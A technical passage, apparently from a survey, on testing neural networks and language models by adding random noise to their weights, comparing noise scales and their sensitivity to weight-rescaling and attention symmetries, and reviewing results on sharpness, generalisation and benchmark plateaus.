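where $m_t$ is the mean absolute weight of tensor $t$ and $H_t$ is the part of the Hessian that belongs to it. Doubling $s$ should quadruple the rise, as long as the noise stays small enough for the formula to hold.

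### Why the mean must be of absolute values

Step 2 averages the absolute values of the weights because a weight matrix has about as many negative weights as positive ones, and these nearly cancel in a signed mean. For a query matrix with 590,000 weights drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, the signed mean is typically about $0.02/\sqrt{590{,}000} = 0.000026$, while the mean absolute weight is about 0.016, roughly 600 times as large. If the signed mean were used by mistake, a test at $s = 10\%$ would add noise of only 0.0000026.

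Normalisation gains don't cancel in this way, because they are usually positive and close to 1. Their signed mean is about 1, so they would get the full noise of 0.1. The mistaken test would barely perturb the matrices, which hold nearly all the model's parameters, and would mostly measure how well the model tolerates noise in its gains. It would also favour large models, since the signed mean of random weights shrinks as a matrix grows.

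Multiplying Gaussian numbers by the tensor's signed mean may not cause an error message, because a negative mean only flips their signs. A simple check is to compare the magnitude of the noise with that of the tensor.

### How large the noise is

For Gaussian weights with mean zero, the mean absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. Weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 therefore have an $m$ of about 0.016, and $s = 10\%$ gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0016. The norm of a tensor is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a tensor with $n$ entries, it is about $0.02\sqrt{n}$ for the weights and $0.0016\sqrt{n}$ for the noise, so the norm of the noise is about 8% of the norm of the weights, whatever the tensor's size.

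The 8% depends on how the weights are distributed. If they all have nearly the same magnitude, as gains near 1 do, the noise has about 10% of the tensor's norm. If 1% of the weights are thirty times as large as the rest, the noise has only about 4% of the norm, because the large weights raise the norm much more than they raise the mean magnitude. A tensor whose entries are all zero, such as an unused set of biases (numbers that a layer adds to its output), gets no noise.

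Every weight in a tensor gets noise with the same standard deviation, regardless of the weight's size. In the Gaussian example, the noise's standard deviation of 0.0016 is 4% of a weight of 0.04 but 160% of a weight of 0.001. About 6% of the weights are smaller in magnitude than this standard deviation.

The noise per weight also doesn't shrink as a model gets wider, which avoids a problem shown in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025). When the total norm of the noise was fixed, wider networks seemed flatter, largely because the same amount of noise was spread over more weights.

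### Which tensors to perturb

Two people who test the same model at the same noise level can get different curves if they perturb different tensors. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which added noise partway through training, left out the output layer because noise there had a very large effect on the rest of training. It also left out the transformer's input layer to save computation. Leaving out these layers in a perturbation test could exclude a large share of the model. For example, the embedding table in the model described earlier, with 768 coordinates and 50,000 tokens, holds about 31% of the weights if the model has twelve layers of the usual proportions.

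A tester can also perturb one part of a model at a time to find where it is sensitive. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) did this with a 40-layer model that named objects in pictures. Each test perturbed between 10% and 100% of the hidden units in a single layer, adding noise to the attention and feed-forward matrices and the normalisation parameters in proportion to each weight. Results like these can't be compared with those from perturbing the whole model at once, because errors from every layer then combine.

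The noise also depends on how software stores the weights. Before adding noise to Pythia models, Urdshals and colleagues multiplied the normalisation gains into the matrices that follow them. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it removes the separate gains that could be perturbed and may change the matrices' mean absolute weights. Some programs store each gain as its difference from 1, so a gain of 1.05 is stored as 0.05. At $s = 10\%$, a tensor of such gains gets noise of 0.005 instead of about 0.1.

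Other programs join the query, key and value matrices into one tensor. Suppose the three are the same size and have mean absolute weights of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The joined tensor has a mean absolute weight of 0.02, so compared with being stored separately, the query matrix gets two-thirds of the noise and the value matrix gets twice as much. To make a result reproducible, testers need to report which tensors they perturbed and how the software stored them.

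### Loss, accuracy and the starting point

The curve can have a different shape for loss than for accuracy, as it did for Chen and colleagues. Recording both takes little extra work and is useful because the curvature formula above applies to the loss, while accuracy is closer to what users care about. When the model writes out its answers, it should always pick the most probable token, so that random token choices don't add to the effect of the noise.

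Two models are easiest to compare when they start with the same training accuracy. Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers (2021), in *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, plotted the change in training accuracy against the amount of noise for image classifiers. They were testing a training method that repeatedly resets the later layers to random values. Their training settings could bring every network to 100% training accuracy, and resetting left the weights about as large as ordinary training did. They could therefore add the same absolute noise to both kinds of network, and the networks trained with resets lost less accuracy at every noise level.

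Ramkumar, Arani and Zonooz (2023), in *Learn, Unlearn and Relearn*, used the same kind of plot to argue that their method of resetting weights leads to flatter minima. Their comparison is harder to interpret because one of the rival methods multiplies every weight by 0.4 before training on each new portion of data, so the final networks may have had weights of different sizes. If so, the same absolute noise would disturb some networks more than others.

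Language models rarely start level. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 60% on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. A fall of ten points costs the first model 18% of its advantage over guessing and the second 29%. One remedy is to plot the share of that advantage that remains,

$$R(s) = \frac{A(s) - c}{A(0) - c},$$

where $A(s)$ is the accuracy at noise level $s$ and $c$ is the accuracy from guessing. Chen and colleagues similarly rescaled their benchmark results to run from 0 to 1, so that they could compare different tasks on one plot.

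Rescaling doesn't remove every effect of starting accuracy. A model that scores higher may also give its correct answers by wider margins, so it takes more noise to overturn them. Where possible, it is better to compare models with the same starting accuracy, for example using copies saved at different points in training.

### Turning the curve into one number

To rank many models, testers usually reduce each curve to a single number, such as the noise level at which performance falls by a set amount. Urdshals and colleagues used the noise level at which the loss rises by 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. They found the same overall pattern with other thresholds.

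The spacing of the noise levels limits the precision of the thresholds. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five image classifiers at eight levels of absolute noise, from 0.0005 to 0.1, and reported the lowest level that reduced each one's accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Two of them, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, tied at 0.01. At the reported levels, accuracy was 40 to 77 points below the original, so the networks had probably lost ten points at well below those levels. The next level down from 0.01 was 0.005, and the two tied networks could have quite different thresholds within that range. Interpolating between levels, or testing more of them near the threshold, would give a better estimate.

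Another option is the area under the curve, which is equivalent to the average accuracy over a range of noise levels. It uses all the measurements, but it can disagree with a threshold, as in this invented example:

| Noise level $s$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 5% | 70% | 66% |
| 10% | 69% | 59% |
| 15% | 40% | 52% |
| 20% | 25% | 45% |

Model A loses ten points of accuracy at a noise level of about 11.6%, and model B at about 9.3%, so A seems more robust. But averaged over the full range of noise levels, A's accuracy is 56.6% and B's is 58.6%. If the test had stopped at 10% noise, A would have done better on both measures. The range and the threshold should be fixed before anyone sees the curves, and the curves are worth publishing.

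### Sampling error in the questions

A benchmark contains a sample of the questions it could have contained. If a model would answer a share $p$ of all such questions correctly, its score on $n$ of them has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be almost three points higher or lower. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

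The difference between two scores has a larger standard error than either score alone. If a model scores 70% without noise on one set of 1,000 questions and 68% with noise on a different set of 1,000, the difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the two-point drop could easily be chance.

Using the same questions with and without noise makes the comparison much more precise, because most questions get the same result both times and cancel out. Suppose the noise turns 30 correct answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into correct ones, for a drop of two points. The standard error of that drop is only about 0.6 points. Using the same questions also helps when comparing two models at one noise level, provided they tend to get the same questions wrong.

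### How many draws of noise

Averaging over more draws of noise reduces the error that comes from the random direction in which the noise moves the weights, but not the error from the choice of questions. How much the direction matters depends on the Hessian. At a minimum where $k$ directions have equal curvature and all others have none, the standard deviation of the rise in loss across draws is $\sqrt{2/k}$ times the average rise. That is 45% for ten such directions and 4.5% for a thousand. A few draws are therefore enough when many directions contribute, but can be misleading when a few steep ones dominate.

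Chen and colleagues plotted a single random direction for each model, because other directions gave nearly identical curves. To support a claim about most directions, they used a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard way of estimating a proportion from repeated trials. If three randomly drawn directions all leave the score unchanged, the bound supports only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that more than 37% of directions do so. To conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% do, at least 44 directions must be drawn, and all of them must leave the score unchanged.

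Reusing random seeds can make comparisons between models more precise. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that a program generates, so two models with the same architecture can receive the same values of $z_i$, each multiplied by the model's own $s\,m$. An unusually harmful draw may then harm both models and partly cancel from the difference between them. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) used this approach when adding noise to the signals inside two models instead of to their weights. It gave both models the same three sets of noise and calculated the results for each set before averaging them.

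Sharing noise seeds probably helps most when the models are closely related, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. In two networks trained separately from different random starts, the hidden units come in an arbitrary order, so the same position in a matrix can have a different role in each. Shared noise is then little better than separate noise, and the only remedy is to use more draws. Sharing seeds also helps little when the models' tensors have different shapes.

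Reusing each draw at every value of $s$ also helps. The test then follows a straight line away from the trained weights, so changes along the curve come from the size of the noise, not from a change in direction. But an unusual direction affects the whole curve, so it is still necessary to test several directions.

### Mean-scaled noise in FLARE

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this same scaling in *FLARE*, though not on language models. They wanted to rank embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, without labelled data. They trained normalising flows, networks that turn complicated data into a simple distribution by reversible steps and can therefore calculate how probable any data point is. Each flow learned to predict one embedding model's vectors from another's. Eight embedding models and eleven datasets gave $8 \times 7 \times 11 = 616$ flows.

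Jiang and colleagues then checked whether the flows depended on precise weight values. They scaled the noise separately for each weight tensor, because a single noise level could overwhelm tensors with small values and barely affect those with large ones. They drew random noise three times at each level and measured the loss (negative log-likelihood) on held-out data. The table gives the relative change in loss across the 616 flows.

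| Noise level $s$ | Median change | Mean change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00% | 0.09% | 5.11% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 0.29% | 9.58% |
| 5% | 0.02% | 1.21% | 38.3% |
| 10% | 0.13% | 3.89% | 81.3% |
| 20% | 1.22% | 16.4% | 389% |

Jiang and colleagues concluded from the small medians that the flows lie in flat basins, apart from a few sensitive outliers. This conclusion fits the lower noise levels better than the highest one. At 20% noise, half the flows changed by no more than 1.22%, so the other half must have risen by about 32% on average to produce the mean of 16.4%. Even if every sensitive flow had risen by the maximum of 389%, about two dozen of them would have been needed to produce that mean.

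When the noise rose from 10% to 20%, the mean change roughly quadrupled, as the curvature formula predicts, but the median change grew about ninefold. Apparently, 20% noise was already too large for the formula to hold for a typical flow.

Such percentages need careful interpretation because the negative log-likelihood of continuous data depends on the units. Multiplying every vector coordinate by ten would add a constant to the loss and change all the percentages, although the flows would be equally good. Jiang and colleagues also took the result as evidence that their rankings aren't due to chance in training. The test only partly supports this, because it examines weights close to those of each trained flow, and retraining from another random start could produce weights outside that region.

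Several of the embedding models were built from the language model Mistral-7B, but their weights stayed fixed while the flows received the noise. Few published tests appear to apply mean-scaled noise to the weights of a transformer language model. Chen et al. and Luo et al. used absolute noise, with one standard deviation for the whole model. Urdshals et al. used both absolute noise and noise proportional to each weight. A noise level of 10% or 0.01 means something different in each of these tests, so their figures can't be compared directly.

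## Why the noise must follow the size of the weights

Many different settings of the weights make a network compute the same function. Some have large weights in one layer and small weights in the next, and fixed-size noise changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. A perturbation test with fixed-size noise can therefore give different results for two networks that compute the same function. Mean-scaled noise solves only part of this problem in the attention layers of a transformer.

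### A sharp copy of every flat minimum

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example. The example relies on ReLU, a function that many networks apply between layers, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$ too. In a two-layer network, one can therefore multiply every first-layer weight by $\alpha$ and divide every second-layer weight by $\alpha$ without changing the network's outputs or its generalisation gap.

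Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the curvature of the loss without changing the function the network computes. For example, a network with one weight per layer computes $f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$. If the weights are positive and the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the squared-error loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-1)^2$, which is zero whenever $w_1w_2 = 1$. At those minima, the second derivatives with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are $w_2^2$ and $w_1^2$, so the trace of the Hessian is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The trace is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although both networks compute the same function. Absolute noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average loss by about 0.01 at the first point and 0.5 at the second.

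In larger networks, the rescaling divides the first layer's part of the Hessian by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the second layer's part by $\alpha^2$. Dinh and colleagues proved that, at any minimum with some curvature, a suitable $\alpha$ makes the largest eigenvalue and the trace arbitrarily large. Every flat minimum therefore has a sharp copy that generalises equally well. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, so ignoring a few steep directions doesn't solve the problem.

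Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. Dinh and colleagues showed that, in these ReLU networks, the region of nearly constant error that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used to define flatness has infinite volume around every minimum, which makes all minima equally flat. Keskar and colleagues' search box depends partly on the size of each weight, but it lets every weight move by at least 0.001, however small it is. Shrinking a layer's weights below 0.001 therefore lets the search set the whole layer to zero, which destroys everything the network has learned.

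Dinh and colleagues accepted that the flatter networks found by ordinary training had tended to generalise better. They concluded that flatness has no fixed meaning until one specifies how the weights represent the function. Their example doesn't show that training ever finds the extremely sharp copies.

Training can still produce weights of different sizes, and this affects measurements of sharpness. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared image classifiers trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, dropout rates and amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. It measured how well sharpness ranked the networks by generalisation gap using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half. The $\tau$ was 0.17 for worst-case sharpness with a fixed radius and 0.64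 for a version that follows the size of the weights. The improvement was largest when only weight decay varied, where $\tau$ rose from −0.30 to 0.53.

### Scaling the noise with each tensor

Suppose $A$ is a rescaling of the weights that leaves the function unchanged, and $T_w$ is the matrix that turns standard Gaussian noise into the noise added at weights $w$. The condition that Kwon and colleagues set for their measure amounts to

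$$T_{Aw} = A\,T_w.$$

In other words, rescaling the weights must rescale the noise in the same way. Mean-scaled noise meets this condition whenever $A$ multiplies whole tensors by constants. If every weight in a tensor becomes $\alpha$ times as large, so does the mean absolute weight $m$, and the noisy weights are

$$\alpha w_i + s\,(\alpha m)\,z_i = \alpha\,(w_i + s\,m\,z_i).$$

With the same draw of noise, the rescaled network therefore computes the same function as the original noisy network. This holds for noise of any size, so the two accuracy curves are identical.

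The rescaling also leaves the expected rise in loss for small noise, $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\sum_t m_t^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_t)$, unchanged. Where the rescaling multiplies a tensor by $\alpha$, it multiplies $m_t^2$ by $\alpha^2$ and divides the trace of that tensor's part of the Hessian by $\alpha^2$. In the example with one weight per layer, the expected rise is $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2(1\times1+1\times1) = s^2$ at (1, 1) and $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2(100\times0.01+0.01\times100) = s^2$ at (10, 0.1).

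Transformers allow several rescalings of this kind, which *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) lists for vision transformers. One can multiply the normalisation gains by a constant and divide the matrix that follows by it, or multiply the query matrix by a constant and divide the key matrix by it. If a normalisation step directly follows a matrix, the overall size of that matrix does not affect the network's output.

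If the function between the two feed-forward matrices is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, scaling one matrix up and the other down by the same factor only approximately preserves the output. GELU turns an input of 1 into 0.84. Doubling the input and halving the output gives 0.98, so even a factor of two noticeably changes what the network computes.

Doubling the weights of the output layer doubles the score of every possible next token. The most probable token stays the same, but its probability rises. With mean-scaled noise, this changes the loss curve but not the accuracy curve. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that, once a classifier gets every training example right, making its scores larger drives both the loss and the measured sharpness towards zero. To correct for this, they divide the scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

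### Why one scale per tensor is not enough for attention

Mean-scaled noise fails when a rescaling affects parts of a tensor differently. An attention layer has several heads, each of which computes its own pattern of attention from its own columns of the query and key matrices. Without position encoding, a head's attention scores depend only on the product $W_QW_K^\top$. For any invertible matrix $A$, one can multiply the query matrix by $A$ and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of $A$:

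$$(W_QA)(W_KA^{-\top})^\top = W_QAA^{-1}W_K^\top = W_QW_K^\top.$$

Suppose a head has two columns in each matrix, all with a mean absolute weight of 0.02. If $A$ multiplies the first query column by 10 and the second by 0.1, the first key column shrinks to a tenth of its size and the second becomes ten times as large. The table shows the effect on a test at $s = 10\%$ that treats each matrix as one tensor.

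| | Query column 1 | Query column 2 | Key column 1 | Key column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute weight, before | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Noise, before | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Noise relative to weights, before | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean absolute weight, after | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Noise, after | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| Noise relative to weights, after | 5% | 505% | 505% | 5% |

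After the change, each matrix has a mean absolute weight of 0.101, which comes almost entirely from its large column. The noise is therefore five times the size of the weights in the small column. Each attention score adds a product from the first columns to a product from the second, and both products now contain a factor that is mostly noise.

If the loss was originally equally curved along both columns, its predicted rise is about 1,275 times as large as before. The formula would stop holding long before the loss rose that much, but the same model would clearly appear far more fragile in the test. Even with factors of 2 and 0.5, the predicted rise is 3.3 times as large.

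Most recent language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, restrict this freedom. They use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved that, with this encoding, the query and key matrices allow only one rotation and one scaling for each pair of columns. In a head with 128 columns, that reduces the free numbers in $A$ from 16,384 to 128. If the two columns in the example formed a pair, they would have to share a scaling factor, but two separate pairs could have different factors.

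Rotary encoding doesn't affect the value and output matrices. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes how multiplying a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix can be undone in that head's part of the output matrix. The two-column problem can therefore arise in the value and output matrices of any of these models. If several query heads share one set of values, the same change must be undone in each head's part of the output matrix.

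Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, applied such changes to versions of GPT-2 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The outputs stayed the same to machine precision, whereas changes outside the permitted set caused large errors. They counted more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. These are only about 1% of the dimensions, but moving the weights along even one of them can greatly change the measured sharpness.

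People also make such changes deliberately. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates the value and output matrices to reduce unusually large values, so that rounding does less damage. Per-weight noise, which is proportional to the size of each weight, can handle the uneven columns in the example above but not rotations. Suppose two neighbouring weights are both 0.02, and a rotation turns them into 0.028 and 0. Before the rotation, per-weight noise at $s = 10\%$ moves each weight independently by about 0.002. Afterwards, it moves one by about 0.0028 and never moves the other. In terms of the original weights, the noise now always changes both by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. If the loss depends mainly on that difference, the rotated model will seem much more robust.

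Before adding noise, a tester can give each query column and its matching key column equal norms by multiplying the smaller and dividing the larger by the same factor. In the example, this restores all four columns to 0.02. With rotary encoding, the tester must treat each rotary pair of columns as a unit. Mean-scaled results then don't depend on how a model divides size between matching columns, though this rescaling doesn't remove more complicated mixtures of columns.

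### Geodesic sharpness

Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) offer a more general solution in *Hide & Seek*. They suspected that these symmetries hide a link between sharpness and generalisation in transformers. Their measure, geodesic sharpness, treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point. It is the largest rise in loss within a given distance of that point, so it is a form of worst-case sharpness.

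It differs from earlier measures in three ways. First, it ignores movements along a symmetry, which don't change the function. Second, it measures the length of a perturbation relative to the matrices being perturbed. If $G$ and $H$ are the query and key matrices and $\xi_G$ and $\xi_H$ are the changes to them, one version of the squared length is

$$\mathrm{tr}\big((G^\top G)^{-1}\xi_G^\top\xi_G\big) + \mathrm{tr}\big((H^\top H)^{-1}\xi_H^\top\xi_H\big).$$

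When a matrix's columns are perpendicular, the formula divides the change in each column by that column's norm. The general formula also handles rotations and other mixtures of columns. A second version measures how much changing one matrix alters the product of the two matrices.

Third, perturbations follow geodesics, the shortest paths in the space left after removing the symmetries. These paths are curved in terms of the original weights. Da Silva and colleagues had no exact formula for them in attention layers, so they approximated each path with a straight line plus a quadratic correction. For weights outside attention, they scaled perturbations by the size of each weight.

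They compared geodesic sharpness with adaptive sharpness, the worst-case measure that uses only this per-weight scaling, in three tests. The first used 50 diagonal linear networks, very simple models that multiply two weights for each input. The second used 72 copies of CLIP, a vision transformer, fine-tuned on ImageNet with different training settings. The third used 35 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between sharpness and the generalisation gap or, for the diagonal networks, test loss. A positive value means flatter models tend to generalise better.

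| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, first version | Geodesic, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Removing the symmetries strengthened the correlation in every case, but its sign varied. The sharper model had the smaller gap in about 85% of pairs of CLIP models, while the flatter model had the smaller gap in 64% to 69% of pairs of BERT models. Da Silva and colleagues can't yet explain why the sign changes, and they acknowledge that this limits the measure's use for prediction. Someone with a new task would not know whether to prefer the flatter model or the sharper one.

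The evidence from BERT is also weaker than the evidence from CLIP. With 35 models, unrelated rankings would typically give a $\tau$ within about 0.12 of zero, so a $\tau$ of 0.38 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the estimate is far from precise. The models' gaps were all between about 10 and 11 percentage points, which left little variation to predict. The first version also depends on a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Across four values of that constant, $\tau$ ranged from 0.21 to 0.28, and the main result uses the value that gave 0.28.

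In further tests on BERT, most of the improvement came from scaling the perturbation correctly. Without the new measure of length, $\tau$ fell from 0.28 to −0.15 in the first version and from 0.38 to 0.01 in the second. Without the curved paths, it fell only to 0.22 and 0.24, respectively.

Random noise can follow the same scaling. If a head's query matrix $W$ has $n$ rows, one can add

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\,ZW,$$

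where $Z$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each row of the noise is then a random mixture of the matrix's own rows. Multiplying $W$ by $A$ multiplies the noise by $A$ as well, so the test gives the same result for every equivalent pair of query and key matrices. The correlations for geodesic sharpness don't show how well such a test would predict generalisation, because they come from a search for the worst perturbation.

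### Comparing the noise scales

Besides absolute, mean-scaled and per-weight noise, researchers use three other scales. Norm-matched noise has a norm that is a fixed fraction of the norm of the tensor it is added to. Initialisation-scaled noise is scaled to $\sigma_0$, the standard deviation of the random initial weights. Researchers use both in studies of how well models withstand later changes to their weights. Filter-wise noise matches the norm of each part of a tensor separately. Kwon and colleagues trace it to a method for plotting loss surfaces of image networks, where each part is a filter that detects one feature. In a transformer, the nearest equivalent is the set of weights that feed into one unit.

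The table gives the noise added to a weight $w_i$ in a tensor $W$. In the filter-wise formula, $w_{(j)}$ is the part of the tensor that contains the weight and $z_{(j)}$ is the noise drawn for that part. The conversions assume Gaussian weights with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Noise | Added to weight $w_i$ | Norm of noise as a share of norm of weights | Setting that gives 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
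| Absolute | $\sigma z_i$ | $\sigma/0.02$ | $\sigma = 0.0016$ |
| Mean-scaled | $s\,m\,z_i$ | $0.8s$ | $s = 10\%$ |
| Per-weight | $s\,w_i\,z_i$ | $s$ | $s = 8\%$ |
| Norm-matched | $s\,\lVert W\rVert\,z_i/\lVert z\rVert$ | $s$ | $s = 8\%$ |
| Initialisation-scaled | $s\,\sigma_0\,z_i$ | $s\,\sigma_0/0.02$ | $s = 16\%$ if $\sigma_0 = 0.01$ |
| Filter-wise | $s\,\lVert w_{(j)}\rVert\,z_i/\lVert z_{(j)}\rVert$ | $s$ | $s = 8\%$ |

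These conversions work less well for tensors with a few very large weights. If 1% of the weights have a magnitude of 30 and the rest a magnitude of 1, then at a setting of 10%, mean-scaled noise has a standard deviation of 0.13 and norm-matched noise 0.32, so norm-matched noise disturbs the ordinary weights about two and a half times as much. Per-weight noise disturbs every weight by 10%, and about 90% of the noise's squared norm falls on the largest 1% of weights.

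Per-weight noise also never moves a weight that is exactly zero, even if moving it would raise the loss steeply. Andriushchenko and colleagues' formula for the expected rise multiplies each weight's curvature by $w_i^2$, so a zero weight adds nothing to it. For mean-scaled noise, the tensor's $m_t^2$ replaces $w_i^2$, so the curvature of every weight in a tensor is multiplied by the same factor.

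The scales also differ in which symmetries affect them. The next table shows whether a test's average result stays the same after each of three changes that leave the model's outputs unchanged. The entries for filter-wise noise apply when the tester scales the noise separately for each column of the query and key matrices.

| Noise | Rescaling whole tensors | Rescaling single query and key columns | Rotating the columns of a head |
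|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Mean-scaled | Same | Changes | Nearly the same |
| Per-weight | Same | Same | Changes |
| Norm-matched | Same | Changes | Same |
| Initialisation-scaled | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Filter-wise | Same | Same | Changes |

Absolute noise passes the rotation test because Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation for every weight has the same distribution after any rotation. A rotation also leaves a tensor's norm unchanged, so it doesn't affect norm-matched noise. The mean absolute weight barely changes if the weights are roughly Gaussian, but it can change more if the rotation spreads out a few very large weights, which *GaugeQuant* tries to do. In that case mean-scaled noise grows, although the model computes the same function.

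A further weakness of filter-wise noise is that it only partly cancels the rescaling of individual units in feed-forward layers, although Kwon and colleagues list it among the scales that do cancel it. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it doubles the noise on the incoming weights, as it should. But each outgoing weight belongs to a different filter in the next layer and makes up only a small part of that filter's norm. Its noise therefore hardly changes and becomes almost twice as large relative to the weight. Per-weight noise avoids this problem.

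No scale in the table works for every symmetry. Mean-scaled noise is a reasonable default for comparing separately trained transformers because it corrects for the sizes of whole tensors and most rotations hardly affect it. Repeating the test with per-weight noise is a useful check because the two kinds of noise have different weaknesses. If both tests give the same ranking of models, uneven columns or a particular rotation is less likely to explain the result.

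### Noise and model complexity in Pythia

Measurements on language models show how much the choice between absolute and per-weight noise can matter. Urdshals and colleagues added both kinds to Pythia models at training steps from about 2,000 to 90,000. They compared the noise each model tolerated with their estimate of its complexity, $\lambda$.

With per-weight noise, models with a larger $\lambda$ mostly tolerated less noise, as Urdshals and colleagues had expected. With absolute noise, the relationship was less clear. They suggest that the weights changed in size during training, which would alter the effect of a fixed amount of noise. Suppose a model's weights double in size while the relative noise it tolerates falls by a third. The absolute noise it tolerates then rises by a third, because $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$. The model would therefore appear to become more robust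 when measured with absolute noise but more fragile when measured with per-weight noise.

Mean-scaled noise would also correct for the growth of whole tensors, but Urdshals and colleagues didn't test it. The clearer pattern also doesn't prove that complexity itself makes a model sensitive to noise. In most of the Pythia models, $\lambda$ rose steadily during training, and tolerance of noise followed the number of training steps in much the same way. Anything else that changed steadily over training could produce a similar relationship.

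The two measurements are also not fully independent. To estimate $\lambda$, Urdshals and colleagues moved the weights randomly near their trained values, with a pull towards low loss, and multiplied the average rise in loss by a constant. This is a kind of perturbation test, so it should agree to some extent with per-weight noise.

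## How language models respond to random weight noise

Adding a little random noise to the weights of a large chat model barely changes its benchmark scores, but adding a few times as much can reduce some scores to zero. Chen and colleagues measured this pattern in detail. Other researchers have since found that a little noise can raise a model's scores, and they disagree about why.

### A plateau followed by a collapse

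Chen and colleagues tested three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model) on four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and AdvBench (harmful requests that a safe model should refuse). For each model, they increased absolute noise in small steps along one random direction. The table shows the share of HumanEval tasks that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

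| Standard deviation of the noise | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.001 | 89% |
| 0.002 | 86% |
| 0.003 | 80% |
| 0.004 | 74% |
| 0.005 | 45% |
| 0.0055 | 11% |
| 0.006 | 0% |

HumanEval has 164 tasks, so the change at 0.001 comes from one or two of them. The model's scores stayed at 84% on GSM8K and 76% on MMLU up to 0.0015, and its safety score stayed at 100% up to 0.001. If the weights in a typical matrix have a standard deviation of 0.02, noise of 0.0015 corresponds to mean-scaled noise of about 9%, and noise of 0.006, at which the model could no longer program, corresponds to about 38%.

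The width of the plateau depended on the model and the skill. In Llama and Qwen, the plateau for programming was narrower than the one for general knowledge, while the plateau for safety was about as wide as the one for general knowledge. In the Mistral model, the safety plateau was much narrower. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main training run creates a wide basin for general abilities, and that later training adds narrower ones for particular skills. They inferred this order without measuring it, because they tested only chat versions. Models without chat training can't hold the conversations their benchmarks require. Difficulty may also affect the width, since they found wider plateaus on MMLU than on GPQA, which has harder questions.

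Among six Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, the smallest had no clear plateau, and its scores declined smoothly as the noise increased. The plateau of the 32-billion-parameter model was nearly twice as wide as that of Qwen2.5-7B. Vision-language models from three developers also showed plateaus, which were widest for reading text in images.

Chen and colleagues found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score intact at a noise level of 0.01, and they gave their sample size as 100,000. At 0.02, the share was still more than 65%.

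These noise levels are hard to reconcile with the table. The same model solved no programming tasks at 0.006, yet still wrote fluent refusals at 0.01. Refusing is easier than programming, but such a large difference is surprising. Chen and colleagues also give the noise level for a later calculation as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. Their evidence supports the claim that most directions are harmless at some noise level, but that level remains uncertain.

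### Why accuracy stays level while the loss rises

Chen and colleagues saw the plateau in right-or-wrong scores but a smooth curve in the model's probabilities. An invented example shows how the same noise can produce both.

Suppose a correct answer takes 100 tokens. At each one, the model gives the right token a raw score 2 points higher than the only alternative, so the right token has a probability of 88%. Noise in the weights changes this 2-point gap by a random amount, independently for each token. The model always picks the token with the higher score, so the answer changes only if the noise makes the wrong token score higher at some point.

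| Standard deviation of the shifts | Chance that all 100 tokens stay the same | Average loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.127 |
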